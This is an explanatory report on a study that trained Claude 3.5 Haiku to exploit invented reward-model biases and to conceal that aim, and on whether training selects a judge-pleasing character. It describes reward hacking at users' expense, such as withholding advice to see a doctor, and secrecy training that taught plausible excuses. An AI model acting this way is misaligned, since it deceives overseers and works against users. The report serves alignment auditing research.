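# Language models trained to exploit reward-model biases, and whether this selects a judge-pleasing character

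## Reward models, their errors and the character a model learns to play

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Developers build it to imitate the ratings that people give, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The imitation is imperfect, and where a reward model scores some feature of an answer too high, the language model tends to pick that feature up. Its answers may become too long, for example, or too ready to agree with the user. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a model documents describing 52 invented errors of reward models and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which it had only read about. The researchers concluded that it had learned to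 aim at high scores for their own sake. Whether they were right, and whether training ordinary assistants could have the same result, affects how far anyone can trust a model that behaves well in tests, because a model that aims at high scores can be relied on to behave well only where good behavior scores well.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers run a neural network over a vast body of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The resulting base model will continue any text it receives. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant.

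In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest form of post-training, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples, something scores them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the one somebody preferred more likely relative to the other.

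The word "judge" will stand here for whatever scores the answers. It may be a human rater, another language model, an automatic test that runs a piece of code, or a reward model. People cannot read and rate every answer that RL produces, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a reward model on those. For each question and answer it puts out a single number, *r*. In the usual design the gap between two such numbers gives the probability that a person would choose one answer over the other:

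P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If answer A scores one point higher, the rater would pick it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for quality, so the reward model can learn to score answers on any feature that helps predict people's choices.

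### Why reward models err

A bias is a systematic error in which a reward model scores some feature of an answer higher or lower than users would. The best-known example is length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains that longer answers are more common among those raters chose than among those they rejected, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. RL then makes padding more likely because it raises the score.

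Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this bias in five reward models. They prepared three answers to each of a set of school arithmetic problems: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (both a little under 200 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one, at 477 words. A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, padded or not. The oldest of the five did no better than chance at ordinary lengths but favored the correct answer at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models now marked long answers down, sometimes below short wrong ones. Length can therefore raise an answer's score with one reward model and lower it with another. A language model with a fixed habit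 of writing at length would score well with only some of these reward models, while one that aimed at the score would need information about which reward model was judging it.

Agreement with the user is a second bias, and a harder one to pin on the raters. Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model had judged correctly without it. The reward models then favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how such a preference grows in training: if agreeable answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers that the starting model already writes, training against the score makes them more common still. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for RL against a reward model built on human ratings.)

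*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded the answers in three sets of human comparisons for how far each went along with the user. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, but the gap was only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome in all three sets. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, so these results don't establish that people simply like flattery. The preference can still do harm, because a reward model trained on many examples of warranted agreement may learn to reward agreement in general.

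### One character among many

The account so far treats the language model as a set of tendencies, each strengthened or weakened by a score. A rival view, which has gained support since 2022, starts from the task of predicting text. People with different beliefs and goals wrote the pretraining texts, so working out what sort of person is writing helps to predict how a text continues.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed this with a small network that learned to write as any of three types of author, though the network as a whole had no particular beliefs. He imagined an encyclopedia in which some authors believe one set of statements, some believe another set, and some believe everything in both. He generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained the network to predict them without telling it who had written what. Of the articles the trained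 network then produced, 31% fitted an author of the first type, 33% fitted one of the second, and the rest fitted only an author who believed everything. After the fifth token, the network's internal state identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for authors of the first type, 89% of the output matched their beliefs.

A character, or persona, is used here to mean a consistent set of traits, beliefs and aims that a language model can write as. Models trained on the public internet can write as a huge number of characters. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as role-playing a character drawn from the novels, interviews, screenplays and forum posts in its training text. The paper adds that a chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor with a script. For example, a chatbot asked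 to think of an object for a game of twenty questions doesn't settle on one. If the player gives up and has the chatbot generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers.

In February 2026 Marks, Lindsey and Olah named the idea and stated it more fully in *The Persona Selection Model*. (Marks is also the first author of the 2025 paper.) They don't claim the idea is original, and they credit Andreas, Shanahan's group, Hubinger and colleagues' *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Byrnes's work from 2024, and *the void* (2025) by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, among others. They claim that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. On this view, discussing the Assistant's beliefs and aims is no odder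 than discussing Hamlet's, a comparison made in Anthropic's summary for general readers.

Stated more formally, the persona selection model treats post-training as the weighing of evidence. After pretraining, the network holds many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative and so on. Each training example consists of an input *x* and an answer *y*. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y* gain weight, and hypotheses under which it would not lose weight. In symbols, for a character *c*:

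new weight of c ∝ old weight of c × P(c answers y to x)

After training, a range of possible Assistants remains, and the current conversation narrows it further. Marks, Lindsey and Olah consider the strictest version of this view, that training only changes how likely each character is, somewhat too strong for the evidence. They leave open how far characters explain a model's behavior.

This suggests asking of any training example, "What sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*?" The answer helps explain some odd results. For example, after researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also stated that the United States has 38 states. The only link between the two is that someone living in the nineteenth century would say both.

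A model can also learn about a character from descriptions, without seeing examples of its behavior. In a 2023 experiment that Marks, Lindsey and Olah cite, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. This is out-of-context generalization, in which a model acts on a fact it learned in training without having seen examples of acting on it.

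A later paper, *Story Imprinting* (2026), reports training GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser turned subtly harmful after an insult. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. In further experiments with two kinds of human character, the Assistant took on more of the quirks of the kind that resembled it. This is what we would expect if the Assistant is one of the model's many characters and is similar to the helpful ones. But the stories were about humans and made no claims about AI, so it is unclear why they should count as evidence about the Assistant. The researchers say the result may conflict with the persona selection model.

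### Habit and aim

If training can select a character, it matters which characters fit the answers that a judge rewards. Suppose two history students, Anna and Ben, have sat many exams under examiners who prefer essays that open with a quotation and run to four pages. Anna writes this way out of habit, because such essays earned her good marks. Ben writes the same essays because he wants whatever examiners reward, and he has noticed that they reward this. Nobody could tell the two apart from their past papers. A week before the finals, both hear that the new examiner likes hand-drawn maps. Anna writes as she always has, but Ben draws a map, even if he thinks it makes the essay worse.

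Philosophers would call Anna's desire *de re*, meaning that it is about the thing itself. She wants quotations and four pages, which happen to be what examiners like. Ben's desire is *de dicto*, meaning that it is about the thing under a description. He wants "what examiners like", whatever that turns out to be. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues use this distinction to define RM-sycophancy, where RM stands for reward model. An RM-sycophantic model has a *de dicto* desire to do what reward models rate highly. If it learns of a new reward-model preference, it adopts the matching behavior, whereas a model that has only acquired the rewarded behaviors does not.

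"Desire" is shorthand here. The researchers say a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from its training. They do not require anything inside the network to represent the objective. RM-sycophancy differs from ordinary sycophancy, which aims to please the user. An RM-sycophantic model does what it believes the reward model scores highly, even when it knows the user would rather it didn't. Since the judge need not be a reward model, the rest of this report uses the broader term "judge-pleasing character" for one that does whatever it believes the judge scores highly, even when it knows users do not want it.

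Reward acts on answers and only indirectly on motives, so it is hard to say whether training can select a judge-pleasing character. Suppose the judge scores padded answers higher and there are three candidate characters. A plain-spoken one pads 5% of its answers, a long-winded one pads 80%, and a judge-pleasing one that knows of the bias also pads 80%. By the updating rule above, one rewarded padded answer multiplies the weights of both the long-winded and judge-pleasing characters by 16 relative to the plain-spoken one. Because both gain equally, rewarding more padded answers doesn't favor the judge-pleasing character over the long-winded one.

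Rewarding a varied set of oddities does less than one might hope to single out a judge-pleasing character. Long-windedness alone does not predict flattery or a fondness for maps, whereas a judge-pleasing character predicts all three. But so does a character that happens to have each of these habits. Only its prior probability counts against it, meaning how natural such a collection of habits looks given the pretraining text. I would not expect anyone to settle that by reasoning alone.

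Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that different motives can all produce behavior that reinforcement learning favors. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) sorts these motives into three broad groups. Some systems would pursue reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Others would pursue it as a means to a further goal. The rest would have a collection of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behavior. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the examples of writing a test's expected results straight into the code and telling users what they like to hear. Ben belongs to the first group and Anna to the third.

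To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a judge preference that the model knows about but that training has never rewarded. Real reward-model biases are seldom suitable, because nobody has a full list of them and it is hard to establish which ones a model has read about or which ones its training has already reinforced. Invented biases avoid these problems, because the model can learn of them only from documents that the experimenters wrote, and the experimenters decide which ones to reward.

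## The experiment: 52 described biases, 47 of them trained

Marks and colleagues built their model to test whether researchers who had no part in training it could discover its hidden aim. They therefore needed a model whose aim they already knew. They could not reward an aim directly, so they trained the model in stages and then checked whether it had picked up the aim they intended.

The researchers started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It had already gone through ordinary post-training, so they were altering a finished assistant rather than building one from a base model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3.5 Haiku on February 19, 2026, so outside researchers can no longer query the original through Anthropic's service for comparison.

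### An invented study

The researchers invented 52 biases and a scientific study reporting them. In the fictional account, a team at the University of Oxford examined more than 500 reward models from 20 companies and published its results in *Nature* in December 2024. The team found that reward models across the industry shared the same odd preferences, which favored behavior users did not want and whose origin nobody could explain. Other groups, including one at Google DeepMind, confirmed the findings, and a late-night television host did a comedy segment about them.

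Fifteen of the biases concern programming languages, nine concern answers in particular human languages, and most of the others concern topics or kinds of writing, from fitness to short stories. Recipes supposedly score higher if they contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs. Python code scores higher if its variable names are in camelCase, like totalSum, instead of the conventional total_sum. German answers score higher if they ask the user for a tip. Answers to health questions lose points if they advise the user to see a doctor, so a model that exploited this bias could do harm. This bias is one of 13 that a model exploits by leaving something out.

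The researchers held five biases out. The model would read about these, but they would never reward it for exploiting them:

- In Spanish, reward models favor answers that contain a color word.
- In Chinese, they favor answers that compliment the user.
- When a user has asked for a poem, they favor a few extra rhyming lines about the task of writing it.
- In discussions of the environment, they mark down any mention of climate change.
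- In discussions of law, they favor a closing reminder to call 911 after witnessing a crime, even where crime has nothing to do with the subject.

The documents attribute to reward models a preference for compliments in Chinese and another for chocolate in omelets. The two preferences have little else in common, except that both are odd.

### Half a million documents

To teach the model about the study, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model, write 522,670 documents set in the fictional world. Each prompt contained a summary of that world and a fact about one of the biases. Sonnet listed types of document that might mention the fact, came up with ideas for each type, and wrote several documents for each idea. The results included paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and webinar transcripts. In one, a food blogger hears that reward models favor chocolate and spends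 weeks testing AI-generated fusion recipes. Another is the abstract of an invented Berkeley study in which 73% of developers report that AI tools have suggested camelCase names.

The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to predict these documents in one pass through the whole collection. They call this stage mid-training, and it works like pretraining. The documents described a fictional world in which reward models have the biases and language models learn to exploit reward-model errors.

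A multiple-choice test then measured how much the model had learned. Of its 67 questions, 29 were four-option questions directly about the biases, 21 involved choosing which of two answers reward models would score higher, and 17 covered background, such as when the Oxford study had appeared. The original Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the correct option an average probability of 42%, which may not reflect any knowledge, since guessing would give 25% on a four-option question and 50% on a two-option one. After mid-training, the average was 90%.

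The model had clearly learned what was in the documents, but it is less clear whether it believed them. Many of the questions mention the Oxford study by name, and a reader who thought the study was a hoax could still say which ingredient it was about. The later tests checked whether the model acted on the documents when nobody had mentioned the study, which would be better evidence of belief.

The researchers put a short tag in front of every document, which affects how to interpret those tests. The model learned to predict the text that followed the tag. They did this for the auditing exercise, because a model that has just been trained on half a million documents about reward models tends to produce similar text when given an empty prompt, which would have revealed the secret. But the tag also seems to have kept what the model had read separate from how it behaved as an assistant. When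 the researchers trained a version without the tag, it exploited the biases more often after reading the documents alone, before they had rewarded it for anything.

### Answers written to maximize the score

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, needed example answers that exploited the trained biases, and the researchers had the model write them. They gave a mid-trained version of it ordinary chat requests and told it, in a hidden instruction, that it was undergoing reinforcement learning and that its goal was to maximize the reward model's score. They also told it to plan each answer in a scratchpad that supposedly neither the user nor the reward model would see. The researchers found that planning helped the model recall the biases and apply them. For example, when asked for a Python function that adds up the multiples of 3 and 5 in a list, the model reminded itself in the scratchpad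 to use camelCase, in line with reward models' current preferences, and then wrote a function called sumMultiples.

The researchers deleted the instruction and the scratchpad, then trained the model on the remaining request and answer. This taught the model to answer a plain request as it would have if told to pursue a high score. From these examples, it could have learned specific habits, such as using camelCase and adding chocolate, or it could have learned to always behave as if the instruction were still there. The second lesson would carry over to biases that never appeared in the examples.

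To exclude the held-out biases from this stage, the researchers removed every answer in which one of them could have applied, whether or not the model had exploited it. For the color-word bias, they removed all the Spanish answers, because each would have taught the model either to exploit the bias or not to, depending on whether it contained color words. For the same reason, they removed Chinese answers, poems and discussions of law or the environment. Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the researchers' name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did the sorting and missed a few examples of held-out biases. The researchers also removed answers in which the model admitted what it was doing.

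Of 98,211 example answers, 74,177 remained. At least one bias appeared in 40,901 of these, or 55%. On average, a trained bias appeared in 31% of the answers where it could have.

### Reinforcement and secrecy

After fine-tuning, the model brought up reward-model biases too readily to be much of a challenge for auditors. When the researchers asked why it sometimes wrote Python in camelCase, it mentioned these biases in 23% of its answers. They therefore used the last stage, reinforcement learning, both to strengthen the trained biases and to train the model not to reveal them.

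One of the 47 trained biases was toward secrecy. In the fictional world, a follow-up study had found that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer that traces a language model's behavior to errors in its training, and higher scores to a plausible excuse.

A quarter of the prompts in this stage were meant to draw out a confession, and the rest were ordinary chat requests. Claude 3.6 Sonnet wrote the confession prompts, and the researchers kept those that had drawn out a confession at least once in four tries. One has the model take an imaginary truth serum and describe the effects before it answers a question about visiting Scotland. In another, a user who has noticed the camelCase asks for the model's editor settings to copy them.

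The judge in this stage only simulated a reward model. Claude 3.6 Sonnet checked each answer for biases and confessions, and a formula turned its findings into a score:

reward = secrecy term (between −5 and 5) + bias term (between 0 and 2)

The bias term rose with the number of trained biases that an answer exploited, though the first counted for more than any later one. Held-out biases did not affect it. An answer that kept the secret would earn between 5 points, if it exploited no bias, and 7, if it exploited many. An answer that exploited just as many but confessed would earn −3, so exploiting more biases could not make up for a confession. On ordinary requests, where there is little occasion to confess, most of the difference between answers would have come from the bias term.

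The researchers left real reward models out of the formula because real ones give lower scores to answers that exploit these biases. The model was learning to satisfy reward models that existed only in the documents it had read. Without real reward models, nothing in the formula rewarded sense or clarity, and the answers became increasingly incoherent with longer training. The researchers stopped after 100 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the model.

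After fine-tuning, 39% of the model's answers to new confession prompts discussed reward-model biases. Secrecy training reduced this to 3%, and the researchers' own reading of the answers suggested that the true figure was even lower. The training also made the model's own account of its motives nearly worthless as evidence, because it rewarded the model for giving a different account. Researchers therefore have to infer the finished model's aims from its behavior or internal activity.

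The researchers then ran a "blind auditing game" to practice finding a hidden aim and to see which methods help. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the documents about reward models and worked out the aim, in one case after a single researcher had spent 90 minutes on it. A fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed after more than 70 hours of work. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an AI investigator with similar tools won the same game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when they pooled the findings of many investigators.

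### How often the model exploited each kind of bias

To find out whether the held-out biases had spread into the model's behavior, the researchers gave it ordinary chat requests at each stage of training. For every answer, Claude 3.6 Sonnet judged which biases could have applied and which ones the answer exploited. This gives the bias exploitation rate:

bias exploitation rate = answers that exploit the bias / answers in which the bias could apply

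Suppose the model writes 1,000 answers, 50 of which contain a recipe, and 20 of those recipes include chocolate. The rate for the chocolate bias is 20/50, or 40%. The 950 answers without a recipe do not count. The rate would not be zero even for a model that had never heard of the bias, because some recipes call for chocolate anyway. The researchers compared the average rate for the trained biases with the average for the five held-out ones:

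| Stage | Trained biases | Held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% ± 2 | 17% ± 4 |
| After the documents | 21% ± 2 | 20% ± 2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% ± 3 | 34% ± 3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% ± 2 | 45% ± 3 |

The documents had little effect on the model's behavior. The held-out rate rose from 17% to 20%, which is within the margins of error, and the trained rate dipped slightly. At this point the model could answer questions about the Oxford study but hardly acted on it, at least in the version trained with the tag.

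Fine-tuning raised both rates by a similar amount. The model exploited trained biases, for example by adding chocolate, in 33% of the cases where it could have, which is unsurprising because its training examples did so in 31%. It also exploited held-out biases, for example by adding color words or compliments, in 34% of cases, even though it had almost no examples of this to imitate.

Reinforcement learning raised the trained rate by only 4 points, although the reward directly favored those biases. It raised the held-out rate by 11 points, although the reward did not depend on the held-out biases. The design of the reward may partly explain the small rise in the trained rate, since an answer that already exploited one trained bias had less to gain from a second, and a quarter of the prompts were there to teach secrecy. It doesn't explain why the held-out rate rose so much.

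The model averaged 45% on the held-out biases and 37% on the trained ones, but this doesn't show that it learned the held-out biases better, because the two sets involve different behaviors. A single color word is enough to exploit the Spanish bias, and plenty of Spanish answers would contain one by chance. To exploit the Python bias, the model has to go against the naming style of most of the Python code it has seen. To exploit the health bias, it has to withhold advice that its original training presumably encouraged. The original model's averages also differed, at 23% on one set and 17% on the other.

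For the same reason, the larger gain on the held-out biases (28 points from start to finish, against 14 for the trained ones) does not show that the model learns biases more easily from reading than from reward. Some behaviors are easier to increase than others. A fair comparison would take one bias, such as the color words, reward it in one training run, hold it out in another, and compare the two rates. The table does support comparisons within each column, and the rate in the held-out column more than doubled.

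The margins in the table are presumably 90% confidence intervals, like those in the researchers' charts. With only five held-out biases, each makes up a fifth of the average, so a bias that went from never to always would move the average by 20 points. A margin of 3 points can hardly account for the choice of those five, and more likely reflects only the limited number of answers sampled. Two more training runs, each with a different set of five, also showed the held-out rate going up, which makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky choice.

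Another possible weakness is that Claude 3.6 Sonnet both scored the answers during reinforcement learning and measured the rates afterwards. If Sonnet mistakenly detected a trained bias in certain kinds of answers, training would have made those answers more common and raised the measured rate. The held-out biases are less affected by this problem because Sonnet's judgments of them were never part of the reward.

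Even at the end, the model passed up more than half of its chances to exploit a bias. The researchers' definition requires a model to pursue an objective consistently, and rates of 37% or 45% meet that requirement only loosely, particularly since the original model was already at around 20%. However, the training examples exploited trained biases less than a third of the time, so the researchers had never shown the model what it would look like to pursue the score thoroughly. The rates fit a model that does what it believes reward models like some of the time, rather than whenever it can.

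### New biases announced in the prompt

The held-out biases had at least appeared in the training documents. A second test used biases that the model had never encountered in training. The researchers put several news articles in a prompt, including one that reported a newly discovered bias of reward models, and asked a question about a different article. In one case, the reported bias was that reward models give higher scores to text with code blocks, the shaded boxes that chatbots use to display computer code, even when the text contains no code. The question was about a new solar panel, and the model put the panel's efficiency figures in a code block.

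There were 14 such biases, all simple enough to check automatically. Some favored a feature, such as em dashes, the word "riveting" or references to Harry Potter. Five features (bulleted lists, parentheses, quotations and the words "nuanced" and "just") appeared in two versions, one in which reward models liked the feature and one in which they disliked it. This is a useful precaution because, if training had merely made the model use more parentheses, it would have appeared to follow the article when the article said reward models liked them but not when it said they disliked them.

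A model might also copy whatever preference it has just read about, no matter whose it is. To allow for this, the researchers ran the same test with articles that attributed the preferences to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English as a second language. They subtracted the average result for these four groups from the result for reward models:

in-context sycophancy score = rate for reward models − average rate for the four control groups

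If the model used code blocks in 30% of its answers after reading that reward models like them, and in an average of 20% after reading the same about the control groups, its score would be 10 points. A model that followed every group's preferences equally would score about zero, however often it used code blocks. The subtraction also cancels out chance appearances of features common in ordinary writing, such as the word "just", because they are equally likely in every condition. The researchers also ran a version with articles about chatbot users' preferences, but left it out of the average because they expected any assistant to give users special weight.

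The original Claude 3.5 Haiku and the model that had only read the documents both scored close to zero. The score then rose during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) put the total rise for this model at 11 percentage points. The Llama model they trained themselves showed only a small rise.

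This result is harder to attribute to habit than the held-out rates. The model learned from the prompt that reward models have these preferences, so it could not have practiced them as reward-model preferences in training. It had to notice the article, connect it with an unrelated question about solar panels, and give the preference more weight because it belonged to a reward model. The 11-point increase means this happened in a minority of answers, but a fixed set of rewarded behaviors would not produce any increase.

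The score is limited evidence about the model's aim because the control groups, mathematicians and language learners, do not grade chatbots. A high score shows that the model treats reward models differently from people with no say over its training, but not whether it would treat a human rater or an automatic test the way it treats reward models.

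## Three explanations of what the model learned

By the end of training, the model often put color words into Spanish answers and compliments into Chinese ones, although nobody had rewarded it for either. There are three broad explanations. On the character account, training selected an Assistant that serves the judge, like Ben, who draws maps because the examiner likes them. On the habit account, the model learned these behaviors without anything in it aiming for a high score. Either the documents had linked the 52 behaviors, so that strengthening some strengthened the rest, or the model learned to act as if it were still under an instruction that the researchers had deleted. On the drive account, something in the network pushes toward high scores, but that aim doesn't belong to any character the network can write as.

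### How much the paper claims

Marks and colleagues concluded that their model had an objective of RM-sycophancy. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because they define an objective by consistent behavior. By that definition, an ordinary chatbot has the objective of answering questions because it consistently answers them. They offer "drive" as another word for an objective, and they allow that a model with one objective may have others that conflict with it.

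Attributing a character to the model is a stronger claim than attributing an objective to it. A character's traits, beliefs and aims are connected, so anyone who knew that the Assistant was a judge-pleaser could predict its behavior in situations unrelated to the 52 biases, such as when a user asks it to list its own mistakes. Knowing only the objective wouldn't support such predictions. A model that consistently does what reward models like would meet the paper's definition whether the cause was a character's aim, a leftover instruction or a mechanism outside any character.

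The researchers acknowledge that a model might have learned the same 52 behaviors for some other reason, and that the reason may not be easy to infer from the behaviors. The auditing team that could only send prompts ran into this problem. It noticed plenty of odd behavior but could not rule out that the developers had trained the model to do each odd thing.

However, in the forum post announcing the paper, Marks and colleagues made a bolder argument about why the model behaves as it does. That argument is the best starting point for the character account.

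### A character that serves the judge

The 52 behaviors include adding chocolate to recipes, giving the atomic numbers of elements in parentheses, ending answers with movie recommendations and naming Python variables in a style that Python programmers mostly avoid. According to Marks and colleagues, nothing links these behaviors except the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly. They argue that when the model also exploits biases it was never trained to exploit, we can be confident that it does so to get a high score. They compare the model to the two daughters in *King Lear* who exaggerate their love for their father because he is dividing his kingdom according to how much each daughter loves him.

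The persona selection model explains how training could produce such a character. Someone who adds chocolate to an omelet may just like chocolate, but that wouldn't explain why he also writes camelCase, recites atomic numbers and never advises a sick person to see a doctor. These habits are easier to describe together if we suppose that he knows what the graders like and gives it to them. Secrecy also fits this description, since flattery stops working once the flatterer admits to it. Pretraining text contains many flatterers, yes-men and students who study the examiner instead of the subject, so training would not have to create the character from scratch.

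The synthetic documents may also have made the character more likely before any fine-tuning began, because they described a world in which language models learn to exploit the errors of reward models. According to the persona selection model, a statement about how AI assistants behave is evidence about the Assistant, just as the statement that Pangolin responds in German was evidence about Pangolin. Marks and colleagues list the documents' explicit discussion of the objective as a limitation, because the objectives of real models may not appear in their training data.

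Bayes' rule shows how quickly a few examples could bring out an unlikely character. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that before fine-tuning the network gives a probability of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the Assistant is a judge-pleaser, and 0.999 to the hypothesis that it is a sincere helper. A judge-pleaser would exploit a given bias half the time, and a sincere helper would show the same feature by chance a tenth of the time. Each example that exploits a bias is then five times as likely to come from the judge-pleaser, so the likelihood ratio is 5. After *n* examples:

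odds of judge-pleaser to helper = (0.001 / 0.999) × 5ⁿ

After three examples, the probability of the judge-pleaser is only 0.11. It rises to about 0.76 after five (odds of about 3.13 to 1) and to nearly 0.99 after seven.

This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats every example as independent. Five recipes with chocolate are barely better evidence than one that their writer wants to please graders. Five unrelated oddities are better evidence, so the variety of the 47 trained biases matters to the argument. The formula also breaks down at the scale of the real experiment, where tens of thousands of examples exploited at least one bias. It would make the judge-pleaser a near certainty after very few examples, yet the finished model passed up more than half of its chances to exploit a bias. A defender of the character account can reply that the training examples passed up even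 more, so the character that fitted them best was a judge-pleaser who exploits biases only some of the time.

A third candidate, the collector, poses a more serious problem. This character has exactly the 47 trained habits, each as strongly as the judge-pleaser has it, but no interest in scores. The likelihood ratio between the collector and the judge-pleaser is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so every example supports them equally, as padding did for the long-winded character and the judge-pleaser. More training on the same 47 biases rules out the sincere helper but doesn't change the relative odds of the collector and the judge-pleaser, which the pretraining text set.

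Only cases outside the training can distinguish them. Suppose the collector uses color words in a tenth of its Spanish answers, as most writers might, while the judge-pleaser uses them in half, having read that reward models score them higher. One Spanish answer with a color word then favors the judge-pleaser by 5 to 1, and five such answers favor it by 3,125 to 1. The earlier calculation used the same arithmetic to describe how training changed the network, but here the network stays fixed and the arithmetic describes how researchers change their beliefs about what training produced.

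Two other characters could pass this test, at least partly, and one is a misinformed helper. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that when a well-meaning model loses reward for refusing to write a test's expected answers into its code, training may make it believe that its developers want the answers there, rather than make it want to cheat. Similarly, a helper who believed that users enjoy chocolate in everything would behave much like a judge-pleaser until somebody corrected it. This explanation fits poorly with the documents, which repeatedly state that users do not want the behaviors, but a model can learn a statement without acting on it. One way to distinguish the two characters is to tell the model convincingly that this user dislikes the feature while the reward model still rewards it. A misinformed helper should then stop adding the feature,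 while a judge-pleaser should keep adding it.

The other character is an eccentric who likes to add irrelevant things to answers. It might add color words, compliments or an extra verse about writing the poem. This character would raise the held-out rates somewhat even if it had read nothing about reward models. It should also produce many oddities that aren't on any list of reward-model biases, whereas a judge-pleaser has no reason to add anything it doesn't expect the judge to like.

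On the character account, the model's behavior therefore depends on its beliefs about the judge. If the documents had said that reward models dislike chocolate, the same character would leave chocolate out. If an article in the prompt said that developers had fixed the camelCase bias, the character should drift back to the usual style, unless training had also made the behavior a habit. Marks, Lindsey and Olah also expect the causes of bad behavior in an Assistant to look familiar, since they would come from traits that people and fictional characters have. *The Persona Selection Model* adds that the network should represent these traits in much the same way whether it is writing as the Assistant or reading about someone else.

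### Habits, associations and a missing instruction

Even if the 52 behaviors are linked only by the knowledge that they score highly, it remains unclear how that knowledge produces them. The character account assumes that the Assistant uses it to pursue a goal. The Assistant wants a high score, recalls that chocolate earns one, and adds chocolate. But the same knowledge could link the behaviors in a cruder way.

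In the half million documents, all 52 behaviors, including chocolate in recipes, camelCase and color words in Spanish, occur near the words "reward model". Training on these documents could have linked the behaviors to one topic inside the network. Fine-tuning then made 47 of them more likely. It could have done so through 47 separate adjustments, or through a single one that makes the topic more active whenever the Assistant answers. The single adjustment would also make the other five behaviors more likely. The network would not compare the scores that possible answers might earn, and it would not need a goal of earning high scores.

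An association links two things regardless of whether one is good for the other. Reward models supposedly give lower scores to answers that suggest seeing a doctor, so doctors are mentioned near the topic in the documents. If the crude form of this explanation is right, the topic makes the model more likely to mention whatever appears near it, so the model would mention doctors more often, whereas a model aiming for a high score would mention them less. The same goes for the held-out bias against mentioning climate change.

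A defender can refine the explanation by supposing that the documents linked the topic to the act of leaving doctors out. This correctly predicts the omission, but it makes the habit account much more like its rival. If the network must register whether reward models like or dislike a feature, then produce the liked features and avoid the disliked ones, it already has most of what we mean by an aim. The accounts still differ in how the behavior should respond to reasons. An association should be strongest for the behaviors that the documents mention most often, whereas a judge-pleaser should respond to how many points each behavior is worth. An experimenter could vary frequency and points separately by writing many documents about a bias with a tiny effect on the score and a few about a bias with a large one.

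The model's response to biases described in the prompt is harder to explain by associations. The topic of reward models would have to make the model imitate whichever of their preferences it has just read about. This is possible, but it would be a general disposition rather than 52 separate links.

The other version of the habit account is that the model may have learned to act as though it were still being told to maximize the score, even though the researchers deleted that instruction from the fine-tuning examples. A commenter on the announcement by Marks and colleagues similarly wrote that the finished model resembled one following strange and detailed instructions, except that it had memorized them instead of reading them in the prompt.

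This explanation predicts that the model will exploit both the held-out biases and the newly announced ones, since a model under orders to maximize the score would use any information it had about the judge. It differs from the character account on whether this aim is the model's own. An employee who pads reports because her manager told her to may be honest, and will stop when he changes his mind, whereas one who pads them to please an outside auditor will look for other ways to please the auditor too.

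In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss the same distinction when describing inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompt so that it asks for the unwanted behavior. A model trained to write insecure code unasked becomes broadly harmful, but a model trained to write it on request does not. The paper compares this to the difference between praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, and praising a child for actual bullying. If the researchers had left the instruction in place during fine-tuning, the examples would have been evidence of an obedient Assistant. By deleting it, they made the same answers look like the work of an Assistant that pursues the score unasked. The two accounts differ on whether the network learned to be that kind of Assistant or learned to behave, in effect, as if the instruction were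 still there.

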